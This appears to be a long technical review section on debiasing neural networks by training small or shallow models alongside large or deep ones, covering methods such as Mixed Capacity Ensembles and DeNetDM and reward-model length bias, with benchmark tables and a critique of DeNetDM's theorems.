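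### Other uses of a small partner

Researchers have also applied the idea to reward models, which score a language model's responses so that further training can favour those people prefer. Reward models often learn that longer responses are better. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) combined a main reward model of 7 billion parameters with a bias model of 560 million in a product of experts, and kept only the main model for scoring. They trained the two together instead of freezing the small one first. They also added noise to the small model's input to obscure the text's meaning and gave it a higher learning rate, so the method's success cannot be attributed to size alone. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a more direct method, in which a lightweight model learns how the reward depends on length without assuming a linear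 relation. Because the researchers already know the bias, the small model only has to fit its shape.

A small model can locate the core feature better than a large one. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches and assign each patch an amount of attention. In a family of models trained without labels, the smallest, with 21 million parameters, placed 76.7% of its final-layer attention inside the box around the bird in Waterbirds images, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters placed 57.7% there. The researchers therefore used a small model to choose which parts of an image to keep and a large one to extract features from those parts. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.8% for the large model on full images, though full images gave better results on two of the five benchmarks.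 Small size alone was not enough, since a small transformer trained with labels located the objects poorly.

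## Training shallow and deep parts together

The two-stage method fails when the frozen small model has learned much of the task along with the bias. An alternative is to train the small and large models together, so that each learns from the other's errors. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, developed this approach for cases where nobody knows the bias in advance, and added a constraint to keep the two models from learning the same patterns.

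### How the joint loss divides the patterns

Let f_l and f_h be the class scores of the small and the large model, and π the share of each class in the training data. The method makes three predictions:

combined: softmax(log f_h + log f_l + log π)

small model: softmax(log f_l + log π)

large model: softmax(log f_h + log π)

The class shares enter separately because both models would otherwise learn them, and the combined prediction would count them twice. Training minimises

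loss of the combined prediction + 0.2 × loss of the small model's prediction.

At test time, Clark and colleagues use the large model's prediction.

Learning a pattern in the large model lowers only the first term, while learning it in the small model lowers both. The small model therefore tends to learn the patterns that either model could learn, and only the large model can learn those too complex for the small one.

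Suppose two classes are equally common and colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images. The best prediction from colour alone has an average loss of 0.325, whichever model makes it. The table shows the total loss for different ways of placing the colour rule.

| Where the colour rule is | Loss of the combined prediction | 0.2 × loss of the small model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.325 | 0.065 | 0.390 |
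| Half the logit in each model | 0.325 | 0.080 | 0.405 |
| Large model only | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.464 |
| Full strength in both models | 0.452 | 0.065 | 0.517 |

The loss is lowest when only the small model uses colour, but splitting the colour rule evenly between the two models raises the loss by only 0.015. The large model could therefore keep half of the rule and still have it when making predictions alone.

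### The independence constraint

To prevent this, Clark and colleagues want the features x_l and x_h that the two models extract to be independent given the label. Among images of the same class, the small model's features should then carry no information about the large model's. Under that condition,

P(y | x_h, x_l) ∝ P(x_h, x_l | y) × P(y)

= P(x_h | y) × P(x_l | y) × P(y)

∝ [P(y | x_h) / P(y)] × [P(y | x_l) / P(y)] × P(y).

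The first line is Bayes' rule, and the second uses the independence. The third applies Bayes' rule again to each model's features and drops factors that do not depend on the label. The result is a product of experts that counts the class shares once. It matches the combined prediction if each model's scores are its own best estimate of the label probabilities, divided by the class shares.

The method imposes this form and relies on training to produce the independence. At every step it fits a simple linear classifier to each model's features, so that each predicts the label as well as it can without the other, and then multiplies the two predictions. If both models' features encode the colour, even faintly, each classifier scales it up to a probability of about 0.9. The product is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988 (the last row of the table), which is far too confident for a clue that is wrong 10%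 of the time. Training can reduce the loss by removing colour from one of the models, and the extra term makes the loss lower when the small model is the one that keeps it.

Changing a model's features also changes the best classifier for them, so the gradient has to pass through the step that fits the classifier. Training then takes 1.3 to 2 times as long.

### What joint training achieved

Clark and colleagues tested the method on data with known biases. For the MNIST experiments they used only 200 images per digit, and a colour cue matched the label in 90% of them. The cue was the background colour, a patch in one corner, or a pair of colours in vertical stripes. They also used VQA-CP, a set of questions about photographs in which the most common answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What color is..." is "white" in the training set and "black"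 in the test set. The last dataset contains ImageNet photographs of six groups of animals. Its test set consists of images that fewer than 5% of classifiers limited to a small patch of the image get right. The background in these images is usually misleading.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on the test sets where the bias does not help. The last column gives results with a bias model built by hand for the known bias. The HANS figure there is the best result from the group's 2019 paper.

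| Test set | Ordinary training | Joint training without the constraint | Joint training with the constraint | Hand-built bias model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, background | 67.8 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| MNIST, corner patch | 58.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| MNIST, stripes | 88.8 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| VQA-CP | 57.7 | 59.1 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| MNLI, hard examples | 75.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
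| ImageNet animals | 78.4 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 87.7 |

Joint training helped in every case, though it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.6 points on data where the bias still held. The constraint helped much less consistently. It raised accuracy by up to five points on MNIST and by almost nothing on text, and it lowered accuracy by a point on the animal photographs. The model classified nearly all the training photographs correctly, which Clark and colleagues think made the fitted classifiers degenerate.

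The large effect on VQA-CP needs qualification. Without looking at the picture, a small model can learn that "How many" questions are answered with a number. Removing everything the small model learns would remove this useful rule too. Clark and colleagues therefore used the small model to rule out very unlikely answers at test time and the large model to choose among the rest. Without this step, accuracy was 66.1% with the constraint but 37.3% without it, which is far below ordinary training. The weight of 0.2 also suited the version with the constraint. At a weight of 0.1, the version without it reached 65.4% with the small model's help, which reduces the constraint's advantage from nine points to three.

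They chose the weight using data that resembled most of the challenge tests, so the method indirectly relies on some knowledge of the biases. However, they used the same weight for every dataset and did not tune anything on HANS.

### How limited the small model has to be

Clark and colleagues first tried the two-stage recipe with the same small models, training each one alone and freezing it, but the large model always did badly, sometimes hardly better than chance. The recipe had worked for Sanh and colleagues, probably because TinyBERT was much weaker than their main model. Clark and colleagues' small model for visual questions had 67% accuracy on the standard version of the dataset, against 73.4% for the full model. It must have learned a good deal of the actual task, like the largest of the small models that Sanh and colleagues tried.

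Joint training probably tolerates a stronger small model because most of the small model's gradient comes from the combined prediction. Once the large model has learned a core feature, the combined error on the relevant examples shrinks, and so does the gradient that would teach the small model the same feature. Only the extra term, which has a low weight, still pushes the small model to learn it. A small model that trains alone, by contrast, keeps learning whatever reduces its own loss.

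Joint training failed when both models had the same architecture. Results were often worse than with ordinary training, and the model meant to absorb the bias matched or outperformed the main model on data where the bias held. The loss function makes this unsurprising. If the bias model can represent every pattern, every pattern it learns lowers both terms of the loss, and the main model doesn't have to learn any. Utama and colleagues had also used two equally large models, but they avoided this problem by limiting the first model's training data.

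For two of the datasets, the small model was a branch that took input from the large model's intermediate layers. On the animal photographs, where the large model was a ResNet-18, a branch after the first residual block worked best, one after the second gave a smaller gain, and one after the third made results worse. On MNLI, branches from layers 3 and 6 of BERT brought no improvement. Clark and colleagues suspect that even BERT's lower layers can represent too much, so they used a separate small model that compares the words of the two sentences.

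### Small experts in reward models

Shen and colleagues trained a main reward model jointly with a small partner. They relied on the partner's higher learning rate and noisy input, with no independence constraint or extra loss for the partner. The noise hides much of the input's meaning but leaves its length intact. After training, the main model's scores varied less with response length.

A model paired with a reward model can be very small if it only has to model length. The fitting model in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* has about 6,400 parameters, while the reward model it corrects has 7 billion. The fitting model receives only an encoding of the response's length, so it has no access to the content. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) instead splits the reward into a quality part and a length part within one model, and discards the length part before the reward is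 used for further training. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that such methods generally handle only one bias, which researchers have to identify first.

Length is also not purely a bias feature, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues, who used two output heads to separate quality from length. This weakened the link between reward and length, but it also lowered the model's overall agreement with human preferences. On prompts where people preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. As with "How many" questions, discarding part of the model also discards anything useful that part has learned.

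### Where in a network an answer settles

Using early layers to capture the bias assumes that bias features are available there and core features mostly are not. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced a measure that helps test this. They record the activations of all training examples at each layer. To classify an example at a given layer, they find the 30 training examples with the most similar activations and take the most common label. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the labels from the input onwards are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, and the network's final answer is cat, the prediction depth is 3, counting the input as layer 0.

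Prediction depth was fairly consistent across random seeds and between similar architectures. Examples with a low prediction depth were usually learned earlier in training, so the order of learning resembles the order of processing through the layers. Answers that settled in earlier layers were also more often right. However, Baldock and colleagues tested on images from the same source as the training data, where a bias feature would still give the right answer. They also found images that the network placed in the wrong class from the first layers on, such as birds in flight that look like aeroplanes. They explicitly do not claim that lowering the prediction depth is enough to make a network accurate.

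*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) used the measure to look for bias features. It calls a bias feature harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the label harder for the model to predict. Otherwise the feature is benign, because the model has an easier way to predict the label.

They tested this with pairs of images placed one above the other. Either image alone was always enough to tell the label. The lower image was the core feature and the upper one was the bias feature. The table's first two columns give the average prediction depth of each kind of image on its own, and the last column gives a ResNet-18's accuracy after the upper image was blanked out. Guessing between the two classes gives 50% accuracy.

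| Core feature (depth) | Bias feature (depth) | Accuracy from the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Vehicles (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Vehicles (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Vehicles (6.8) | 99.5% |

The network ignored the bias feature when that feature was harder to learn than the core feature, and relied on it almost completely when it was easier. Whether a feature is harmful also depends on the architecture. In one example, the position of a white patch indicated whether a digit was even or odd. A fully connected network learned to use the patch, but a network that ignores where things are in an image could not.

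Harmful features showed up as a cluster of unusually low prediction depths. Murali and colleagues trained a network with 121 layers to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition have a chest drain, which is a treatment rather than a sign of the disease. In the first epoch, the predictions for many examples already settled at layers 4 and 40, and heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without.

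A low prediction depth shows that something in the image is easy to use, but not whether it is a bias feature. Plain digits also have a low depth because they are easy to recognise. The low depth for the X-rays was suspicious because the diagnosis is known to be difficult even for radiologists. Dagaev and colleagues' "too-good-to-be-true" argument requires the same judgement of difficulty.

Linear probes measure single features more directly. In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA and found that gender generally became less decodable in deeper layers. By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, found common bias features in both the low and the high layers of language models, but fewer of the other features in the low layers. An early layer can serve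 as a bias model because it lacks most core features, even if the bias is just as present in higher layers.

### Using early layers to correct the rest

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) put a small bias classifier on layer 3 of BERT-base. The classifier adds half a million parameters and trains together with the main model. Its loss updates only its own parameters, so it uses layer 3's representations without changing them.

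The two classifiers reweight each other's training examples. If the bias classifier gives the right label a probability b above 0.8, the example's weight for the main model falls to 1 − b. If the main model gives the right label a probability below 0.5, that probability becomes the example's weight for the bias classifier. This second rule limits how much the bias classifier learns from examples that the main model still predicts poorly. The method also adds random noise to the words with the highest attention weights in the bias classifier, which makes it harder for the later layers to rely on those words.

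This raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 71.2% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 83.2%. On the version of FEVER without wording clues, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 63.8%. Removing the noise lowered HANS accuracy to 68.6%. Removing the rule that limits the bias classifier lowered HANS accuracy to 64.6% and MNLI accuracy to 81.5%. Without that rule, the classifier became more accurate and more confident, and so took useful examples away from the main model. The bias model again learned too much, although its size was fixed.

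Ghaddar and colleagues report that layers 3 and 4 worked about equally well, although Clark and colleagues had seen no benefit from layer 3 of the same kind of model. Whether an early layer is shallow enough evidently depends on how the method uses it. A weight that changes only when the bias classifier is very confident may do less damage than a product of experts that uses every prediction. Ghaddar and colleagues also used the challenge tests to help choose the layer.

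In the methods so far, the early classifier mainly changes how much each example counts or what error remains. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, use it to erase features. An auxiliary network learns to predict the label from an intermediate layer, without affecting the main network. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and updates the layers below it to make it assign every class the same probability. This makes the information it used to predict the label harder to find, so the later layers have to use what remains.

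Unlike example weighting, the sieve does not need bias-conflicting training examples. In BAR, a set of photographs of six human activities such as climbing, every training image shows the activity in its usual surroundings. With a validation set that also contained only usual surroundings, the sieve reached 65.8% accuracy on test images with unusual surroundings, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. Part of this gain may come from the pretrained network that Tiwari and Shenoy started from, because ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining reached 60.9% in the same comparison. On CelebA, accuracy on bias-conflicting faces rose from 52.5% to 88.0%.

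The sieve can erase an easy feature without the network learning the hard one well. Tiwari and Shenoy tested it on images of digits stacked on photographs of vehicles. The digit and the photograph both always indicated the label in training, and the validation set was used to favour the photograph. The sieve completely removed the network's reliance on the digit, but accuracy from the photograph alone reached only 62%, compared with 58% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Shah and colleagues had shown that a network can learn to tell such vehicles apart when it has no other feature to use.

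The validation set also determines which feature the method erases. When the validation set favoured the digit, the tuned method kept the digit. The position of the auxiliary network is also tuned on the validation set, and the best position ranged from the first to the third of the main network's four groups of layers, depending on the dataset. The method needs no labels for the bias, but if the validation data contain the same bias as the training data, tuning may favour the wrong feature.

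Bayasi and colleagues make the early layers more like the late ones. They first train a network with two classifiers, one on an early layer and one on the last. Within each class, they then group the examples by their early-layer features. Examples in the same group tend to share a property other than the label, such as gender or background. One added loss pulls each group's feature distribution towards that of the whole class in the last layer, which also makes the groups more alike. Another brings the two classifiers' predictions closer together.

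On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.3% to 87.8%. It still reached 83.3% without the loss that aligns the groups, so about two thirds of the gain came from the early classifier and its agreement with the late one. The group-aligning loss mattered more on photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone is the bias feature. Worst-group accuracy there was 36.7% with ordinary training, 46.5% with the method but without that loss, and 59.2% with the full method. The choice of early layer made little difference on Waterbirds, where results ranged from 85.4% to 87.8% across three positions. Aligning an early layer with the last one seems less risky than treating the early layer's predictions as bias, because it doesn't penalise a core feature found in the early layer.

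### Early exits and the case for simplicity

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) starts from what looks like the opposite assumption, that a preference for simple solutions should reduce bias. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan argue that a network follows a more complicated rule if it combines a digit's colour, the texture behind it and the letters next to it than if it uses only the digit's shape. In this paper, a solution is simple if it uses few layers and few parts of the image, whereas in most of the other work a feature is simple if a network learns it easily.

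Their networks have four exits, each with its own classifier. A gate at each exit estimates whether the prediction there is correct, and the network stops at the first exit where the gate estimates that it is. During training, examples that would stop at an earlier exit get less weight at the next one. A separate loss trains the classifiers to ignore parts of the image that give little support to the correct label.

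Shrestha and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-18 on Biased MNIST, in which a digit's size, colour, background texture, texture colour, neighbouring letters and letter colours each match the label 95% of the time. The modification raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 36.8% to 65.0%. On COCO-on-Places, which shows objects against typical backgrounds, it raised accuracy from 35.6% to 43.4% on test images whose backgrounds were not typical of any of the objects. On BAR, the gain was about one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs.

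The extra exits and the loss on image parts both improved accuracy on Biased MNIST, which fell to 35.9% with only one exit at the end and to 48.2% without that loss. Ignoring parts of the image helps mainly with cues that lie away from the digit. The letters next to the digit no longer affected accuracy, but the digit's colour still did. The network correctly classified 96.3% of digits in their usual colour and 61.5% of the others.

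Choosing a different exit for each image did not improve accuracy on Biased MNIST. The three exits used at test time scored between 65.1% and 65.5% when each classified all the images. The benefit therefore came from training with several exits, and exiting early mostly saved computation.

The design is also closer to Mixed Capacity Ensembles than the argument for it suggests. Shrestha and colleagues train the first and shallowest exit to amplify bias, by giving more weight to examples it already gets right, and they never use its predictions at test time. On COCO-on-Places, this exit learned the backgrounds and hardly anything about the objects. It correctly classified 67.2% of objects on their typical backgrounds but 11.2% of those on misleading ones, which is about the accuracy of guessing among nine classes.

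The network does use the next exit, and the results there show the risk of treating an easy answer as a good one. With typical backgrounds, 54.6% of the images left at this exit, which classified 94.7% of them correctly. With misleading backgrounds, 39.4% still left there, but the exit classified only 27.5% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 40.1% when it had to classify all the images with misleading backgrounds, so the gate was selecting images that the exit was more likely than average to get wrong.

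## Giving the bias to the deep branch instead of the shallow one

DeNetDM ("debiasing by network depth modulation") also trains two networks jointly, but its designers expect the deeper one to learn the bias feature. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2024 and published the final version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year.

### The two stages

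In the first stage, a deep and a shallow branch each turn the image into a list of features of the same length. The method adds the two lists and passes the sum to a shared linear classifier f:

prediction = softmax(f(deep features + shallow features)).

Training minimises only the ordinary loss of this joint prediction. Because f is linear, adding the features has the same effect as adding the branches' logits, apart from a constant offset for each class, so the method is a product of experts. The researchers set one branch's features to zero to find out what the other has learned.

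On Colored MNIST, both branches are fully connected, and the deep one has two more layers. If every layer has 100 units, the shallow branch has 245,400 parameters and the deep one has 265,600, only 8% more, so this comparison comes close to isolating depth. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BAR, the branches are a ResNet-20 and a three-layer convolutional network. On BFFHQ and CelebA, they are a ResNet-18 with roughly 11 million parameters and a four-layer convolutional network with about 3 million.

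The shallow branch should come out of this stage less biased, but it may be too simple to capture a complicated core feature. The second stage therefore freezes both branches and trains a third network, the target, with two losses. One is the loss of a product of experts in which the target takes the shallow branch's place:

prediction = softmax(f′(deep features + target features)).

Here f′ is the target's own classifier, which starts as a copy of f. Since the deep branch already supplies the bias feature, the target lowers its loss most by learning something else. The other loss, knowledge distillation, trains the target's own predictions to match those of the shallow branch. After training, only the target is used.

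### Two theorems about rank

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues justify the design with two theorems. According to the first, bias-conflicting examples vary in at least as many directions as bias-aligned ones if the core feature has the same distribution in both sets. This is plausible within a single class, since bias-aligned sevens are all green and bias-conflicting sevens come in nine other colours.

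The proof then counts the bias feature as one extra dimension for the aligned examples of all classes together, which is wrong for Colored MNIST. The aligned images of the ten digits have ten colours, which span the same three dimensions of red, green and blue as the colours of the conflicting images. The theorem allows the two ranks to be equal, but the method then has no difference in rank to use. The theorem also has to refer to an idealised distribution, not to a training set. At 99% alignment, a training set has only 600 conflicting images, which can't span more than 600 dimensions, while the 59,400 aligned ones can.

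There is a larger gap between this theorem and the next, which concerns the rank of features rather than of sets of examples. The researchers connect the two by assuming that digit shape has a higher rank than colour because it takes more bits to store. That is reasonable for digits, but BFFHQ would require a person's age to have a higher rank than their gender, which is less obvious.

The second theorem applies to features that are equally and maximally informative about the label but differ in rank. Deeper layers are more likely to keep the lower-rank features. In a numerical version of the paper's example, colour needs 10 dimensions and shape needs 15. A shallow network with 30 usable dimensions has room for both, while a deep one with 10 can keep only colour.

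Bias-conflicting examples break the assumption that colour and shape carry equal information about the label. With ten equally common digits, the label carries 3.32 bits. Shape provides all of them, and colour provides 3.21 at 99% alignment. This small difference matters because the proof relies on two claims: a network has to keep at least one feature in full to minimise the training loss, and it will keep the one with the lowest rank. If colour alone no longer minimises the loss, the same argument favours shape at any depth where the network has room for it.

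### The counting behind the second theorem

The theorem's formula comes from two lemmas in which every layer removes a fixed share ε of all R directions at random. Lemma 1 gives the probability that a layer removes a feature of rank r as C(R, εR) / C(εR, r), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This is not a probability, because it can exceed 1. If a layer removes four of ten directions and the feature has rank 2, the formula gives 210/6 = 35. The correct probability that both of the feature's directions are among the four is C(8, 2) / C(10, 4) = 28/210, or about 0.13.

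The lemmas also contradict each other, because a feature's probability of survival rises with its rank in the text of Lemma 1 but falls in the conclusion of Lemma 2. Either can be true, depending on whether survival means keeping at least one of the feature's directions or all of them. When a layer removes four of ten directions, a feature of rank 1 survives with probability 0.60. A feature of rank 2 keeps at least one direction with probability 0.87 and both with probability 0.33. The theorem's proof requires the network to keep the whole feature. Lemma 1 is instead an attempt to count the cases where a feature disappears completely, so there a feature survives if any of its directions remains.

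Lemma 2 does not establish its rate either. The proof derives a ratio of (1 + 1/r)ᵈ, where d is the number of layers, but then treats it as r⁻ᵈ. For r = 5 and d = 3, (1 + 1/r)ᵈ is 1.73, while r⁻ᵈ is 0.008. In any case, the theorem gives only upper bounds on the two survival probabilities, which cannot show which probability is larger.

A consistent version of the idea is easy to write down, although it is not in the paper. Suppose that each direction passes through each layer with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that a feature is usable only if all its r directions pass through all d layers. The probability of survival is then about

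0.9^(rd).

| Layers | Survival at rank 1 | Survival at rank 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | about 4,600 |

The advantage of the lower-rank feature grows exponentially with depth, as the theorem is meant to show. The formula differs from the one on Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues' conference slides, where survival is proportional to r⁻ᵈ, so depth would never reduce the survival of a rank-one feature.

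But even the repaired formula assumes that a network loses features at random, whereas gradient training strengthens the weights that carry any direction that helps reduce the training loss. With the table's numbers, a 20-layer network would lose even a rank-one feature seven times out of eight, yet DeNetDM's ResNet-20 branch learned the bias feature almost perfectly. A probability closer to 1 would remove this conflict, but the formula would still not account for the labels, which determine what training preserves.

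*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses gradient training on a task where the core feature is whether two inputs differ and the bias feature is simpler. In that analysis, the bias feature competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it. The suppression results from this interaction, not from layers happening to drop the core feature's directions.

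### What the probes found

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also tested their account by training linear probes on the last layer before the classifier, using data without the correlation. In untrained networks with three, four and five layers, colour and digit were both harder to decode in the deeper networks, and decodability fell faster for the digit. Untrained networks give the fairest test of the random-loss idea, because training has not yet adjusted them to preserve useful directions.

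The pattern still held early in ordinary training. Colour quickly became easy to decode from both the three-layer and five-layer networks, but the digit was easier to decode from the three-layer one. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corruption was slightly easier to decode from the ResNet-20, while the object was easier to decode from the three-layer convolutional network.

In larger networks, the relation with depth was less regular. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corruption could be decoded with about 99% accuracy from a ResNet-8, a ResNet-32 and a ResNet-50. Accuracy for the object, which is the core feature, was lowest in the deepest network but highest in the middle one, at 18.7% for the ResNet-8, 24.3% for the ResNet-32 and 12.9% for the ResNet-50 (guessing would give 10%). A ResNet-50 also usually has wider layers and a different kind of block from the smaller two, so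 depth is not the only difference.

### Benchmark results

The table gives test accuracies in per cent for ordinary training, DeNetDM and logit correction. Logit correction is the strongest competing method on most of these datasets, and it also creates new training examples by mixing existing ones. The test sets for BAR and BFFHQ contain only bias-conflicting images.

| Dataset | Conflicting training examples | Ordinary training | Logit correction | DeNetDM |
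|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.3 | 63.5 | 74.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.6 | 88.2 | 93.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1 | 34.6 | 38.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4 | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| BAR | 1% | 57.7 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| BAR | 5% | 68.6 | 74.3 | 79.6 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.7 | 70.0 | 75.7 |

On Colored MNIST, DeNetDM's gain over ordinary training was larger when bias-conflicting examples were rarer. It gained 39 points when they made up 0.5% of the training data and 16 points when they made up 5%. On CelebA, DeNetDM reached 81.0% accuracy on dark-haired women, a bias-conflicting group in the paper's version of the dataset, compared with 47.0% for ordinary training and 76.8% for Just Train Twice.

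For every dataset except Colored MNIST, the researchers took the competitors' figures from earlier papers with matching set-ups. Group DRO, which uses bias labels to minimise the loss of the worst group, scored 57.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting examples, one point more than DeNetDM, although the researchers write that DeNetDM clearly outperforms it. DeNetDM needs no bias labels for training, but the researchers tuned it on a small validation set that had them.

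The method's only test on text used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". Its worst-group accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 58.6% for ordinary training and 70.3% for logit correction. This result is encouraging because the method had not been seriously tuned, but it is a single figure with no measure of variation.

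Most of the benefit comes from the first stage, as the next table shows for data with 1% conflicting examples. The table lists percentage accuracy on conflicting and aligned test images.

| Model | Colored MNIST, conflicting | Colored MNIST, aligned | Corrupted CIFAR-10, conflicting | Corrupted CIFAR-10, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow branch after stage 1 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 37.4 | 72.4 |
| Target, product with the deep branch only | 81.5 | 95.9 | 35.7 | 81.6 |
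| Target, distillation only | 83.4 | 89.9 | 38.3 | 68.5 |
| Target, both losses | 84.4 | 89.2 | 39.5 | 69.5 |

The full second stage adds only one or two points of accuracy on conflicting images. The paper reports a larger overall gain on Colored MNIST, from 81.6% to 85.0%. But overall accuracy is an average over the two kinds of image, so it can't be 81.6% if the shallow branch scores higher than that on both, as the paper also reports. The separate scores imply an overall accuracy of about 83.9%.

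The target model trained only in a product with the frozen deep branch was slightly less accurate on conflicting images than the shallow branch. Its 81.5% on Colored MNIST is still far above the 44.8% that Nam and colleagues measured for ordinary training. This variant follows the two-stage recipe of Sanh and colleagues, except that the frozen bias model is the deeper of the two jointly trained branches. Evidently, a bias model doesn't have to be small to be useful, as long as it has learned little besides the bias.

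### What depth contributes

To test whether the difference in depth matters, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues repeated the first stage with two branches of equal depth. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on conflicting images over five random seeds. A classifier that used only the bias feature would score 0%.

| Dataset | First branch | Second branch | First branch's accuracy | Second branch's accuracy |
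|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5 layers | 3 layers | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 layers | 5 layers | 44.9 ± 22.3 | 17.3 ± 7.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 3-layer network | 3.0 ± 1.3 | 38.5 ± 1.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 | 19.5 ± 11.2 | 24.4 ± 16.9 |

With unequal depths, the deep branch relied almost entirely on the bias feature in every run, and the shallow branch took most of the core feature. With equal depths, the outcome varied greatly with the seed.

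On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the difference in depth may do little more than determine which branch learns which feature. The average accuracies of the two branches add up to 44 with equal depths and 42 with unequal ones, as expected if equal branches separated the features just as well but it was random which branch learned which. On Colored MNIST, the sums are 62 with equal depths and 85 with unequal ones, so equal branches apparently also separated the features less completely.

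The deep branch kept relying on colour even when colour predicted the label much less reliably. With 20% conflicting images in training, it classified only 3.2% of the conflicting test images correctly, while the shallow branch reached 94.5%. A network trained alone would be penalised for every mistake that colour causes, but the shallow branch can correct the deep branch's mistakes in the joint prediction.

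Depth, rather than parameter count, decided which branch relied mainly on the bias feature. The deep branch did so whether it had more parameters than the shallow branch, about as many, or fewer. On Colored MNIST, the shallow branch scored between 83.1% and 83.9% on conflicting images regardless of relative size. But extra capacity helped it on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the core feature was difficult. There it scored 29.8% when it was the smaller branch, 28.6% when the sizes were similar and 39.1% when it was the larger.

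The exact depths mattered in a less orderly way. The following results are for Colored MNIST.

| Layers in the shallow branch | Layers in the deep branch | Difference | Accuracy on conflicting images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 72.2 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 91.2 |

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues conclude that a larger difference in depth helps. The two pairs that differ by four layers did best, but the pair with 6 and 7 layers beat the pair with 6 and 8 by eleven points. A shallow branch with four layers also did better than one with three when the difference was the same. In the repaired survival formula, how much more strongly the deep branch favours the low-rank feature depends only on the difference in layers, so the pair with 6 and 8 layers should match the pair with 3 and 5. Instead, it scored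 eleven points lower. They report no variation between seeds for this comparison. The pair with 3 and 5 layers scored 80.5% here and 83.2% in the earlier comparison, so small differences may be noise.

Depth alone does not explain the results for the larger ResNets either. A ResNet-32 used as the shallow partner of a ResNet-50 reached 30.9% on conflicting images, while a ResNet-8 reached only 20.3%, although its depth differs much more from the ResNet-50's. The object had been easier to decode from the ResNet-32 early in training, so decodability predicted the result better than depth did, though two pairs are weak evidence.

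### How both assignments can work

DeNetDM seems to contradict the methods that give the bias to the small model, but these methods differ in more than the assignment.

| Method | Model that gets the bias | How that model is trained | What favours this assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT, with 2 layers | Alone, then frozen | Limited capacity |
| Utama and colleagues | A full copy of BERT-base | Alone, then frozen | Few training examples |
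| Mixed Capacity Ensembles | The smaller model | Jointly | Limited capacity and an extra loss on this model |
| DeNetDM | The deeper branch | Jointly | Greater depth, with no extra loss |

A model trained alone is likely to learn the easy feature, whatever its depth. In the probe experiments, the three-layer and five-layer networks both picked up colour first when trained in the ordinary way. If the three-layer network had been stopped early and frozen, it would probably have made a good bias model for the two-stage recipe. But when the same kind of network was trained jointly with a deeper one, it ended up learning digit shape. Whether a shallow network learns the bias or the core feature therefore depends on how it is trained and what it is paired with.

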